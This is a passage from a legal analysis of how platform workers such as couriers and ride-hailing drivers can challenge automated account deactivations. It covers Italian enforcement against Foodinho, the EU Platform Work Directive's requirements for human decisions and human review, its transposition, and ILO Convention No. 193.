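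Foodinho made some changes during the inquiry. By the end of February 2024 it had removed "bad rating" and "many reassignments" from the possible reasons for a block in its system. It said it had never used either in Italy, where the law forbids platforms to exclude riders for refusing orders. It had also drafted new messages, including one for accidents and one that promised details of the accusation and instructions for replying. But when the authority issued its decision, more than two years after Galassi's death, the company was still not using the new messages, which existed only in English.

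### Regulators and lawsuits

The Italian inspectors had access that the drivers in Amsterdam lacked. They viewed Foodinho's internal systems through staff accounts, obtained figures for every blocked account in Italy and read some of the messages between a manager and an employee. They also found that the system gave every Italian rider a "rating" of 4.5. According to the authority, Foodinho itself had not known about this rating, so a worker suing the company could hardly have asked for it.

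An authority's orders also apply to the whole system, so they can help riders who cannot afford a lawyer or do not know that software blocked them. But none of the Garante Privacy's 2021 orders restored an account or compensated a rider. The fine came to about €139 per registered rider, and riders received none of it. In 2024 the authority examined whether Foodinho's procedure was lawful, so it did not have to decide whether any particular one of the 6,369 deactivations was justified.

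A rider can ask a court to restore his account and award his lost earnings. He can also argue that he is an employee, or that employment law should protect him because the platform organises his work. *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), a handbook by the trade union NIdiL CGIL, reports that Italian courts have accepted such arguments in cases that NIdiL CGIL and two other unions promoted against companies including Deliveroo and Glovo. Winning on either argument may help a rider more than a right to human review, because it can protect him against dismissal.

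Lawsuits can also address the treatment of more than one worker. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's shift-booking system was discriminatory, which Nardocci (2021) describes as the first ruling of its kind by a national court. In 2023 a court in Palermo agreed with unions that Foodinho had to give them information about its automated systems. The Palermo court found that Foodinho had not proved its claim of human involvement, and that any such involvement would have come before the final stage of the decision anyway.

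Court rulings and regulatory decisions can support each other. The Garante Privacy cited the Palermo ruling in its 2024 decision, and a rider whom Foodinho deactivated in 2022 could use the authority's findings to challenge the company's account of its manual checks. The rider would still have to bring his own claim and show how the deactivation had harmed him.

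## The EU Platform Work Directive

In the Amsterdam cases, drivers could rely on Article 22 of the GDPR only if a decision was fully automated. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, removes that condition for work platforms. It gives workers a right to the reasons for a decision and a review of it, even if an employee made the decision with help from software. It also bars platforms from using automated systems alone to block accounts.

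Workers normally cannot use these rights until their country has put them into national law, a step called transposition. A directive obliges member states to take this step, and the national law then binds companies. The EU adopted this directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to transpose it. Twenty-three of the 27 missed the deadline.

### Companies, workers and systems covered

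Under Article 2, a company is a digital labour platform if it provides a service at a customer's request and at least partly by electronic means, such as an app, organises people's paid work as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them. The company can have its headquarters anywhere, as long as the work takes place in the EU.

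The directive's definition excludes companies that mainly help people share assets and websites that only display advertisements for service providers. Haász (2026), writing for the Hungarian news site 444, names Airbnb, Bolt and Uber as examples of the platforms at issue, but the directive's preamble gives short-term rental of accommodation as an example of an excluded service.

The directive defines a "platform worker" as someone who has an employment relationship, or should have one based on the facts, while the broader term "person performing platform work" includes anyone who works through a platform, regardless of how their contract classifies them. The rights concerning account decisions apply to the broader group. They must also cover people who work through an intermediary, such as a driver whose contract is with a fleet company that supplies drivers to a ride-hailing app.

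The directive has a wide reach mainly because it defines automated decision-making systems to include any system that a platform uses to "take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers. Restricting, suspending and terminating accounts are among the listed examples. It is therefore enough that a fraud score supported the decision, whereas under the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling a worker might have to prove that an employee relied strongly on the score. A platform also can't avoid the directive's duties by buying its fraud software from another company, since the preamble makes clear that they apply whoever runs the system.

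The Directive does not define "support", and there will be disputes over borderline cases. Suppose an employee reads a passenger's complaint, decides to close the driver's account, and then opens his record, where a poor safety score confirms her view. The platform could argue that the score played no part in the decision. If a court agreed, the driver would have no right to reasons or a review under Article 11, which covers only decisions that an automated system took or supported. Platforms have an incentive to make this argument, but those that organise nearly everything through software will probably find it hard to argue convincingly.

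### What platforms must disclose beforehand

Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers which automated systems it uses and which kinds of decision those systems take or support. It must also disclose the grounds for restricting, suspending or terminating an account, the main parameters the systems use and their relative importance, and how a worker's data or behaviour influences the result.

Workers must receive a concise version by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. They can also request a detailed version. Their representatives get the detailed version before the platform starts using a system.

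A company like Foodinho would have to disclose in advance that it treats almost simultaneous bookings as a sign of fraud. Article 9 has no exception for fraud detection, although a platform could probably withhold the exact threshold, because it only has to disclose the "main" parameters. This general information will not tell a courier what happened in her own case. But if the platform blocks her on a ground it never listed, she has an obvious objection.

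Workers can also take the data from their work with them, including ratings and reviews, and have the platform send it directly to another company. A driver who loses his Uber account after five years of good ratings could show those ratings to a competing platform. This may reduce the harm of losing the account, though it doesn't help him get it back.

Article 7 bans platforms from processing some kinds of data altogether, including data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Platforms also may not try to predict whether she will join a union, or identify her by comparing her face with a database of many people. According to the preamble, this last ban does not cover selfie checks, which compare a worker's photo with her own earlier picture and often lead to account blocks. Platforms may still use these checks if the GDPR and other laws permit it.

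### The human decision requirement

Article 10(5) requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker.

This requirement would change how platforms work more than its brief wording suggests. At Foodinho, for example, a person would have had to decide on each of the almost 150 blocks a day that software imposed in 2022. The article makes no exception for urgent cases, so if a passenger reports a drunk driver at three in the morning, the platform needs someone on duty who can suspend the account. That person can act at once, because the article does not require an investigation first.

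Requiring a human decision seems excessive for some routine blocks. An employee who confirms that an insurance certificate has expired adds little unless the software has misread the date. Platforms may argue that nobody "decides" anything when a document lapses, because the contract already makes access conditional on a valid document. They may also say that a human made the decision by writing the rule that the software applies. Foodinho used a similar argument about its scoring system in 2021, and the Italian data protection authority rejected it. If courts accepted it here, platforms could describe almost any automatic deactivation in the same way, and the requirement would have very little effect.

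Article 10(5) does not specify how much thought the human must give to the decision, so an employee who confirms two hundred fraud flags in a shift could satisfy its literal wording. The preamble presents the requirement as an addition to the GDPR, justified by the serious effects of these decisions. Courts will probably borrow the GDPR's standard, under which human involvement must be more than symbolic, because otherwise a platform could comply by having someone click to approve each automated decision.

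### Who must be competent, and who has protection

The directive gives tasks to three kinds of staff besides the person who makes the decision. One employee could do several of these jobs, but the conditions attached to them differ.

| Person | Task | Competence, training and authority | Protection from dismissal for doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight staff, Article 10(2) | Monitor and evaluate the effects of automated systems | Required, including authority to override automated decisions | Yes |
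| Decision-maker, Article 10(5) | Restricts, suspends or terminates the account | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Contact person, Article 11(1) | Discusses the facts and reasons with the worker | Required for this task | Not mentioned |
| Reviewer, Article 11(2) | Reconsiders the decision at the worker's request | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The platform must employ enough oversight staff and may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing their job. At least every two years, it must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers and involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, or that a system creates a high risk of discrimination, it must take steps to prevent this in future, which may include changing the system or no longer using it.

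An employee who reviews individual cases may need this protection more. If she restores many accounts that the fraud team closed, she makes the team look careless and may cost the company money, so a manager could well pressure her. A court might extend the protection to her on the ground that she overrides automated decisions. National lawmakers could avoid the uncertainty by expressly naming reviewers.

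The contact person must have the authority "necessary to exercise that function", which is to discuss and clarify the decision. They may therefore be able to explain why the platform closed an account but not to reopen it.

### Reasons, review and correction

Article 11 gives workers several rights, which apply at different times.

A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, including one about pay or the allocation of jobs. According to the preamble, this right also covers the lack of a decision. The platform must provide the explanation orally or in writing "without undue delay" and give the worker access to a contact person.

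For more serious decisions, the platform must give the worker a written statement of reasons, even if she doesn't ask for one. These decisions include restricting, suspending or terminating her account and refusing to pay her for work. The statement must arrive no later than the day the decision takes effect, so a platform can still block someone without warning if it gives its reasons the same day.

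The worker can then request a review, or a representative such as a union can request one for her if national law allows it. The directive sets no deadline for the request and does not require the worker to have completed a minimum period of work. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks of receiving the request, and the reply must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". A message saying only that the platform has looked at the case again and stands by its decision would not be enough.

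The directive does not require the platform to hear the worker before blocking her, or to let her keep working during the review. The reviewer can be the employee who made the original decision. National laws can be stricter on all these points, because the directive sets only minimum requirements.

Article 11(3) requires a platform to correct a decision only if it "infringes the rights" of the worker, and a wrong decision may not do so. Suppose a platform deactivates a courier over a missing order, and a review shows that she delivered it. An employee would normally have a right not to lose her job over something she didn't do. But if the courier is self-employed, her contract may let the platform end the relationship for any reason or none, and the platform could argue that its mistake infringed no right.

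The preamble makes this argument less convincing. Its examples of infringed rights include labour rights, non-discrimination and the protection of personal data. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so a false record of theft infringes the courier's rights even if her contract gives her very little. This probably covers most factual mistakes. It is less helpful if the facts are correct but the punishment is too harsh, for example if a platform permanently deactivates a courier who was late three times.

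### Whether the reviewer must be human

Article 11 is headed "Human review", but the paragraph that creates the right to a review requires the "digital labour platform" to respond to the request and does not mention a human. A company could therefore try to comply by having a language model reread the file and write a precise, well-argued reply.

The best argument for allowing automated reviews is that the lawmakers said so explicitly when they wanted a human to do something. Article 10(5) requires a human being to act, and Article 11(1) requires a contact person, but the paragraph on reviews mentions only the company.

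The case for requiring a human is stronger. The heading is part of the directive, and the preamble twice refers to "human review" when explaining how these rights relate to those of business users. The European Commission understands the right in the same way, and on the day of the deadline it described the directive as providing "access to human review of significant decisions", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It would also be odd if a human had to suspend an account but software could reject the appeal. Refusing to lift a suspension is arguably a decision to keep the account suspended, in which case Article 10(5) applies directly.

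A court would therefore probably require a human reviewer for account decisions. It is less certain that a court would require one for decisions about pay or job allocation, which software is usually allowed to make initially. A platform could still have software draft the reply for an employee to sign, which would again raise the question of whether the human involvement is only symbolic.

### Business users

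The directive's preamble expressly extends the rights to transparency, human monitoring and "review of significant decisions" to people without an employment relationship, such as independent contractors. Self-employed workers lose the review rights in Article 11 only if they are also business users under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, a 2019 EU law on how online intermediaries treat the businesses that sell through them.

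A business user is a company, or an individual acting in a professional capacity, that offers goods or services to consumers through an online intermediation service. Such a service must help businesses and consumers deal directly with each other. It must also be an "information society service", which in EU law is roughly a service that a company provides online.

A self-employed plumber who offers repairs to households through an online marketplace, at prices he sets, is probably a business user. A translator whose clients are all companies is not a business user, because she does not serve consumers. A restaurant that sells meals to consumers through a delivery app is a business user. The courier usually carries the meal on behalf of the platform, which charges the customer for delivery, so she is probably not offering the customer a service of her own. A differently written contract could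 make this less clear.

Ride-hailing drivers may or may not be business users, depending on the platform. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that Uber's service connecting passengers with non-professional drivers was a transport service, not an information society service, partly because Uber had decisive influence over the conditions of the rides. If the same reasoning applies to Uber's professional drivers, they are not business users and Article 11 protects them. In 2020 the court reached the opposite result for a Romanian app that put passengers in touch with licensed taxi drivers but did not set the fares or control the drivers' conduct. Those taxi drivers could well be business users. Platforms that exercise more control over their workers are therefore less likely to be able to use the exclusion.

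Business users have some rights of their own under the 2019 regulation. The intermediary must give them a statement of reasons when or before it restricts or suspends their account. If it ends the whole service, it must give the statement at least 30 days in advance, with some exceptions, including for repeated breaches of the terms. The intermediary must also have a free internal complaints system, handle complaints within a reasonable time and answer each person individually. Small intermediaries do not need such a system. If the intermediary reverses its decision, it must restore access without undue delay.

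The regulation's 30 days' notice is better than anything in Article 11, but the regulation is otherwise weaker because it sets no fixed deadline for an answer and does not require a human to consider the complaint. Business users also have no right to a contact person under the directive. Their exclusion applies only to Article 11, however, so Article 10(5) still requires a human to make the original decision, and Article 9 still requires the platform to disclose its grounds for deactivation.

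In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus because newer EU laws cover much of what it covers. Some parts, including the definition of a business user and the rules on suspensions and complaints, would stay in force for several years because other laws refer to them. The Omnibus is not yet law, so the regulation still applies. If those parts eventually expire and nobody amends the directive, Article 11 could exclude the plumber by reference to a regulation that no longer gives him any rights.

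### Courts, evidence and fines

A worker who disagrees with the outcome of the review needs someone outside the platform to decide. Article 18 requires member states to provide "timely, effective and impartial dispute resolution" and adequate compensation when a platform infringes rights under the directive. Both requirements also cover people whose contracts have ended, which will include many deactivated workers. States can choose between courts, tribunals and other bodies, and the directive does not limit how long a case may take or how much it may cost the worker.

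Article 21 may make such cases easier to win. National courts must be able to order a platform to disclose any relevant evidence in its control, including confidential information, and must have effective means to protect that information. The drivers in Amsterdam had to bring separate claims for their data under the GDPR. With a disclosure order, a court deciding whether the deactivation was lawful could examine the fraud score, the employee's notes and perhaps how long she spent on the file.

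Unions and other organisations with a legitimate interest must be able to take part in proceedings and act for one or more workers. Platforms may not punish workers for complaining. If a worker shows facts suggesting that the platform ended her contract because she used her rights under the directive, the platform must normally prove that it had another reason. The preamble extends this protection to workers whose accounts are suspended.

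Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 on data protection matters, and can fine platforms up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with Uber's 2023 revenue, the limit would be about $1.5 billion. Member states must also set their own penalties for breaches of the directive, which must reflect how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how many workers it affected. It is unclear whether a late reply to a request for review is a data protection matter, a labour matter or both, so two authorities in the same country might each leave it to the other. The directive requires them to cooperate, which should reduce that risk.

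### The courier case and the two-week deadline

If the hypothetical courier works in a country that has copied the directive into its law word for word, and she is not a business user, she has the same rights under Article 11 whether she is an employee or self-employed.

A human must decide whether to block the courier on day 0, and the platform must send her written reasons the same day. If the fraud system blocked her on its own, the platform has broken Article 10(5). If an employee looked at the system's flag before blocking her, the flag supported the decision, so she can have the decision reviewed. Under the GDPR, she might have had no right to a review in that case.

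The worker can speak to the contact person as soon as she loses access, and may learn that the customer had entered the wrong address. She asks for a review on day 10, and the platform must reply by day 24. Under the GDPR's ordinary time limit, she might have waited until about day 40, so the directive could prevent the loss of about 46 hours of work. She has still lost about 69 hours of work by day 24.

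The deadline for correcting the decision is harder to work out. Article 11(3) requires the platform to correct a decision that infringes her rights "without delay", and no later than two weeks after "the adoption of the decision". This deadline can be read in at least three ways.

| Reading | Latest day for correction | Paid hours lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks from the decision to block her | Day 14 | 40 |
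| At the same time as the reply to her request | Day 24 | About 69 |
| Two weeks from the outcome of the review | Day 38 | About 109 |

The first reading fits the words best, because the same sentence refers to "the decision referred to in paragraph 1", which is the original block. But it produces a strange timetable. The platform must correct the mistake ten days before it has to answer her, and if she had asked on day 15, the deadline for correction would already have passed.

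Under the third reading, the platform receives a request, decides on it and then has two weeks to act. That order is sensible, but Article 11 calls the outcome of a review a "reply", not a decision, and it is hard to see why a company would need two weeks to restore an account that it can block immediately. The second reading is a compromise that relies on the words "without delay" and treats the fixed limit as something of a drafting error. The preamble does not settle the matter because it only calls for correction "without undue delay" and gives no number of days.

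The literal reading makes more sense if the duty to correct does not depend on a request, and Article 11(3) does not require the worker to ask for a review first. A platform that blocks someone would then have two weeks from the decision to find and undo its own mistake. If it discovers the mistake only on day 24, it still has to correct it immediately, but it is ten days late, which could matter for compensation and fines. This can be harsh on a platform that could not have known about the mistake, for example if the only proof of delivery is a photo that the courier does not send until day 20. An authority could take this into account when it sets the fine.

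In July, Italy's government sent the lower house of parliament a draft law that follows the literal reading (Camera dei Deputati, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831*, 2026). The draft gives the platform fourteen days from the adoption of the decision it must correct, and the Italian grammar leaves little room for another interpretation. Other countries could choose a different reading until the EU Court of Justice rules on the point.

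Restoring the courier's access does not replace the earnings she has lost. The directive requires the platform to offer compensation where correction "is not possible", and the platform might argue that it owes nothing more once she can work again. She could answer that correction is not possible for the past 24 days, or claim compensation under Article 18. Her average of 20 paid hours a week over eight months would help her prove the amount, even if her contract never guaranteed her any work. The Italian draft explicitly leaves her free to claim for any further damage after a correction.

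### The four states that met the deadline

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia transposed the directive in time, according to Haász's EUobserver news article *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, which draws on Stawiska (2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia.

Italy's law, Legislative Decree 208/2026, has been in force since 2 December, according to Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026). The July draft went further than the directive in several places. For example, it made a decision to limit, suspend or close an account void if software alone took it. The directive only requires a human to decide and does not specify what happens to the account if none did. A void decision would give a rider a strong argument that he never lost his right to work through the app, and he would not have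 to prove that the block was also unfair. NT+ Lavoro, the employment law service of the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, confirms in *Su accesso e continuità del rapporto non può decidere l'algoritmo* that only a person may make decisions to limit, suspend or close an account.

The Camera dei Deputati's draft also comes closer to requiring a human reviewer. It calls the right a "human review of automated decisions" and makes the contact person responsible for both explaining and reviewing the decision. That person must have adequate competence, specific training and the necessary authority. This would fill two of the gaps in the directive. However, the employee who reviews a decision may be the same one who has just defended it to the rider.

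Some of the Italian draft is less favourable to workers. A platform would have fifteen days to give an explanation on request, one day longer than it has to answer a request for review, although the directive requires explanations "without undue delay". The draft also applies the duty of correction to a decision "taken by the automated system", while the directive includes decisions that a system merely supported. Read literally, the draft would exclude most lawful deactivations, because a human has to make those decisions. An Italian court would have to interpret the wording in line with the directive where possible.

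Under the draft, a platform that doesn't answer a request for review in time faces a fine of €1,000 to €6,000 for each worker. The fine for failing to correct an unlawful decision is €2,000 to €12,000, doubled if the platform has closed the account. The national labour inspectorate imposes these fines, and the data protection authority keeps its own powers under the GDPR. The amounts are small for a large platform that makes an occasional mistake, but they could add up to millions for one that ignores requests from thousands of riders.

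Estonia's economics ministry aimed to transpose the directive minimally, according to Baltic News' *Bolt*. *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*, published by the Estonian Trade Union Confederation (EAKL), reports that the draft law required humans to make significant decisions about accounts and gave workers the right to request explanations and challenge decisions. The ride-hailing and delivery company Bolt said the draft would not change much for it. Bolt may already have people making these decisions, or it may expect the law to demand little. Wolt, a delivery company, objected to the wording of the presumption that platform workers are employees.

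A right to "challenge" a decision is vaguer than Italy's "human review", and countries that transpose the directive minimally can carry its ambiguities into national law. Lithuania and Slovakia must also guarantee workers at least a written reply within two weeks. Beyond that minimum, all four countries can decide how independent the reviewer must be and whether the worker can keep earning during the review.

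### What workers in the other countries can rely on

Haász reports that about ten of the other 23 countries had finished consulting employers and unions or had published work plans. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had implemented parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, and France's labour minister had said France would be late.

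The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to court, but the process is slow. It normally begins with a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to respond. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that the Commission sent such letters about several other directives in September 2026. The EU Court of Justice can eventually impose fines. Simet and Bacciarelli give the example of Germany, which the Court fined €34 million in 2025 for transposing a whistleblower directive late. The fine came more than three years after the deadline, and such fines do not go to the people who went without protection.

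Until Germany or France writes the directive into national law, a courier there cannot sue a private platform directly under Article 11. The EU Court of Justice has held since the 1980s that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private person or company. A courier could rely on a sufficiently clear provision against a public body, but few delivery platforms are state-owned.

A worker can still use the directive indirectly. Because the deadline for putting it into national law has passed, national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. If a country's contract law requires good faith, for example, a judge could hold that good faith requires a platform to give written reasons and answer an objection within two weeks. How much this helps depends on each country's law, because a judge cannot use the directive to override the law's clear wording.

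The courier could also claim compensation from the state, which is liable in principle if its failure to transpose a directive causes someone a loss. She would have to show that a proper review would have restored her account, or at least that the missing rights cost her money. Hardly anyone will bring such a case over a few weeks' lost earnings without a union's support.

For now, a courier's most useful rights are those that predate the directive. Under the GDPR, she can request her data wherever she lives in the EU, and she can have a solely automated decision reviewed. If she counts as a business user, she can demand reasons and file a complaint under the 2019 regulation. If she can show that she is an employee, she can use her country's dismissal law.

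Stawiska reports that unions warn other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. Article 26 of the directive prevents a government from using transposition as a reason to reduce the general level of protection for platform workers. But a government can give a different reason for the same change, and the article refers to "platform workers", which the directive defines as people with an employment relationship. A self-employed courier would have to rely on the preamble, which is broader and rules out using the directive to reduce any existing rights in the field.

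## The ILO convention and laws in Ontario and Karnataka

The Platform Work Directive binds only EU countries. Its nearest worldwide equivalent is Convention No. 193, a treaty on platform work. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Delegates vote individually, and each member state sends four: two representing its government, one representing employers and one representing workers.

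The governments of China, Japan, Germany, France and South Africa voted for the convention, according to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026). The United States and New Zealand voted against it, while Britain and India abstained. The American delegate objected that overly rigid rules would hinder innovation and harm the workers they were meant to help. On the review of automated decisions, however, the text is flexible enough that two countries could both comply with it and still give a deactivated courier very different rights.

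### What the convention requires

A convention binds governments, which then have to regulate companies. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) allows them to do this through legislation, collective agreements, court decisions or a combination of these. It covers employees and self-employed people, whether they deliver meals or label data online. A country may exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if including them would cause substantial special problems, but it must consult employers and workers first and give the ILO its reasons.

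Article 13 requires platforms to tell people, before they start work, whether automated systems monitor or evaluate their work or generate decisions about it, and how far this affects their working conditions or access to work. Workers' representatives must get the same information. Unlike the EU directive, Article 13 does not require platforms to list their grounds for closing an account.

Article 14 requires governments to ensure that platforms use automated systems responsibly and in line with fundamental rights at work. The ILO recognises five such rights: freedom of association and collective bargaining, a safe workplace, and freedom from forced labour, child labour and discrimination. A fraud system that singled out union organisers would clearly conflict with this article, but one that mistook one courier for another probably would not.

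Article 15 gives workers two rights when an automated system has generated a decision. They can request a written explanation of significant decisions that adversely affect their working arrangements and access to work. They can also request a review if the decision suspends or deactivates their account, ends their engagement or withholds money due to them. Governments must ensure that platforms provide both with "appropriate human involvement."

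Article 17 requires governments to prohibit suspensions and deactivations on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. Article 21 requires easy access to fair and effective dispute resolution and to appropriate remedies. It does not specify who should decide the dispute, how quickly or at what cost.

De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that Article 21 also limits what platforms can put in their contracts. De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, discloses that he assisted the Workers' Group during the negotiations and had earlier written a draft convention at the request of the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC). He thinks a clause that forces a worker to bring a small claim in a distant country would be hard to reconcile with easy access to a remedy. Uber's Canadian contracts once contained such a clause. Under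 it, David Heller, who delivered food for Uber in Toronto, would have had to go to arbitration in the Netherlands and pay about US$14,500 in initial fees. The Supreme Court of Canada held the clause invalid in 2020.

### When it takes effect

The convention enters into force twelve months after two countries register their ratifications with the ILO. It then binds each further country twelve months after that country ratifies. No country appears to have ratified it yet. In September, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their labour minister to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*, a news report from a global federation of building workers' unions. Even if two countries ratified this month, the convention would not bind anyone before December 2027.

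The ILO's constitution requires every member state, including those that voted against a new convention, to put it before its parliament or other competent authority within a year, or 18 months in exceptional cases. The state does not have to ratify it. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, three lawyers at the American employment firm Littler, predict in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers* that dozens of countries, including many in Europe but not the United States, will probably ratify this convention.

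The convention may have some influence before then. *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post, points out that national courts sometimes use ILO standards to interpret their own law, even when those standards do not bind them. A judge could use Article 15 this way, but would first have to decide what it means. The post also proposes using the convention as a benchmark for workers outside platforms.

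### How the wording changed

The ILO negotiated the convention at two annual conferences. At the first, in June 2025, delegates got through only about 15% of the proposed text, according to *International Labour Conference 2025*, a report by the employment industry association WEC. The ILO's staff published new drafts in August 2025 and March 2026. Delegates then had less than two weeks in June 2026 to finish the rest.

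The adopted text is weaker than the August draft on automated decisions and deactivation. The amendments that ITUC (2025) proposed show the draft's wording.

| Subject | Draft of August 2025 | Adopted convention |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | Any decision that affects working conditions or access to work | Significant decisions with an adverse impact |
| Review | "Human review", which ILO staff proposed to change to "review conducted by a human being" | "A review of decisions, as appropriate", with "appropriate human involvement" |
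| Prohibited grounds for deactivation | Discriminatory or otherwise unjustified | Discriminatory or otherwise unlawful |

The last change may matter most to a courier. If a platform closes her account over a theft she did not commit, the deactivation is unjustified, but whether it is unlawful depends on her country's law and, if she is self-employed, on her contract. De Stefano argues that "unlawful" includes breaches of general principles such as good faith, and therefore covers groundless or arbitrary deactivations. This reading could help a courier in Germany, where good faith is a basic rule of contract law, but would help less in England, where contract law recognises no general duty of good faith.

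Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026) shows that the March 2026 draft still included the word "unjustified". Privacy International and two other organisations already considered that draft insufficient because it set out no procedure. They wanted platforms to give notice before a deactivation, explain it when it took effect, and keep the account open during any human review the worker requested. The convention contains none of these requirements. ITUC had asked for a right of appeal with a substantiated reply and an effective remedy, which Article 15 does not provide either.

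De Stefano reports that the spokespersons for employers and workers negotiated the compromise on Articles 14, 15 and 17 in private, in the presence of the committee's chair, Barbados's labour minister Colin Jordan. The talks ran through the night and ended the day before the vote, according to Dawn's *World’s first gig work treaty heads towards ILO approval* (2026). Governments then received a finished deal. The European Union's closing statement to the committee, *ILC114* (2026), called this a "fait accompli" and "unacceptable", although the EU still supported the convention.

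Lawyers often interpret a disputed phrase by looking at what negotiators said about it, but there is little on record for these articles, which makes them harder to interpret. De Stefano concludes that the text must be the main guide, and that what governments said in the committee when they first saw the deal may carry some weight.

Delegates also ran out of time for the Recommendation, a non-binding companion meant to give governments more detailed guidance. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants future negotiations to complete it. The March draft had moved several protections out of the convention and into the Recommendation, including specific language on discrimination and on harm to health from automated systems, and provisions on surveillance of workers' communications and union activity. For now, these protections are in neither document.

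### The qualifiers in Article 15

Article 15 applies only where an automated system "generated" the decision, while the EU directive also covers decisions that a system supported. If a fraud system flags a courier and an employee then closes her account, a platform could argue that the employee generated the decision and the system only informed it. Article 13 partly supports this argument, because it distinguishes systems that "monitor or evaluate work" from those that "generate decisions", and a fraud score looks more like an evaluation.

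A government could reasonably read the convention more broadly and treat a decision as generated by the system if the employee merely confirmed its result. But the convention does not specify how much an employee has to contribute, so any country that copies its wording could face the same dispute that Uber's drivers fought in Amsterdam over symbolic human involvement.

The right to a review applies "as appropriate". This could mean the kind of review should fit the case, so that an expired licence needs only a quick check while an accusation of theft needs a proper inquiry. It could also mean some cases need no review, and a platform would probably argue that serious fraud is one of them. The first interpretation is better, because the article already limits reviews to lost accounts, lost engagements and unpaid money, and it is hard to think of a deactivation for which no review would be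 appropriate.

The convention requires platforms to act "without unreasonable delay" and lets each government set its own time limit or leave the matter to the courts. The directive gives platforms two weeks to reply to a request for review. A reasonable time should depend partly on what the worker loses by waiting. A month may be acceptable for a dispute over a small deduction, but it is a long time for someone with no income.

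The phrase "taking into account the classification of status in employment" lets a government give self-employed couriers a simpler procedure than employees. It reflects what employers wanted from the talks. Chambers' *Shaping the future of work*, an account by a member of the British employers' delegation, describes how hard employers worked to have the convention distinguish employment from self-employment.

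The article probably does not let a government deny self-employed workers the right entirely. The convention defines platform workers "regardless of their classification", and where it limits a right to employees, as with the minimum wage, it does so expressly. De Stefano argues that status can affect how the article operates but that self-employed workers remain covered. It is less clear how much of the right a government could remove before it became meaningless.

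A related problem is that Article 15 mentions suspension and deactivation but not restriction. Discussing the same words in Article 17, De Stefano suggests that "suspension" can include hiding a worker from customers or blocking her from some jobs, because these measures suspend the normal functioning of the account. ITUC had asked for the word "restriction" in that article because such measures can harm a worker as much as a suspension. The negotiators did not add it, which makes De Stefano's interpretation harder to defend.

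### Whether a person must conduct the review

De Stefano argues that Article 15 requires meaningful human review, in which a person can assess the decision, consider the worker's explanation, examine the facts and reverse the outcome. He says a purely automated reassessment would not be a real review if it relied on "the same data, parameters, and logic" as the original decision.

De Stefano's objection is convincing if the platform runs the same fraud system again. But a platform could use a different system and give it the courier's statement and her photo of the delivery. That system might reach a different result, so the objection would not apply. The case for a human reviewer would then have to rest on the requirement of "appropriate human involvement".

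The platform could argue that it meets this requirement if its employees design the review system and check a sample of the results. Article 15 requires platforms to "have" human involvement, but does not say that a person must decide each case. The drafting history also favours the platform, because the negotiators saw the words "human review" and the staff's even clearer alternative, and adopted neither.

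There are also good arguments that the convention requires human involvement in every review. The human involvement has to be part of "giving effect" to the worker's rights to an explanation and a review. If employees looked at one case in fifty, the other 49 workers would get a review with no human involvement. The EU told the committee that the convention establishes "the principle of human review" for decisions that severely affect workers. Its statement carries some weight because EU governments would have to implement the article, but they already have a similar rule and so have a reason to read the convention the same way.

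MacDonald and colleagues are more sceptical of the provisions on automation. They report that the provisions were very heavily contested, partly because they arguably regulate technology, which is outside the ILO's mandate, and they think it is hard to know how countries will implement them. In summarising Article 15, they mention the written explanation and the human involvement but omit the review, which is the only part that could restore an account.

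The objection about the ILO's mandate is weak. Since 1982 the organisation has had a convention that requires a valid reason for dismissal and lets employees appeal to an impartial body. Losing access to paid work is a labour matter whether a manager or a fraud system is responsible. The doubts about implementation are more serious. A country could ratify the convention and still let software handle most reviews under light supervision. The ILO's committee of experts, which examines countries' reports, might criticise a law that allowed this but could not strike it down.

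De Stefano's conclusion is therefore the better reading, but a worker could not count on it. If a country copied Article 15 word for word and the fraud system had blocked the courier by itself, on day 10 she could ask for an explanation and a review. If the authorities considered 30 days reasonable, she would have her answer on day 40, about as late as under the GDPR's ordinary time limit. If an employee had looked at the flag first, the courier might have no right to an explanation or a review.

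### Ontario

Ontario and Karnataka both passed their laws before the ILO adopted its convention. Neither can ratify it, because the ILO's members are countries, but their laws show how far existing rules are from Article 15.

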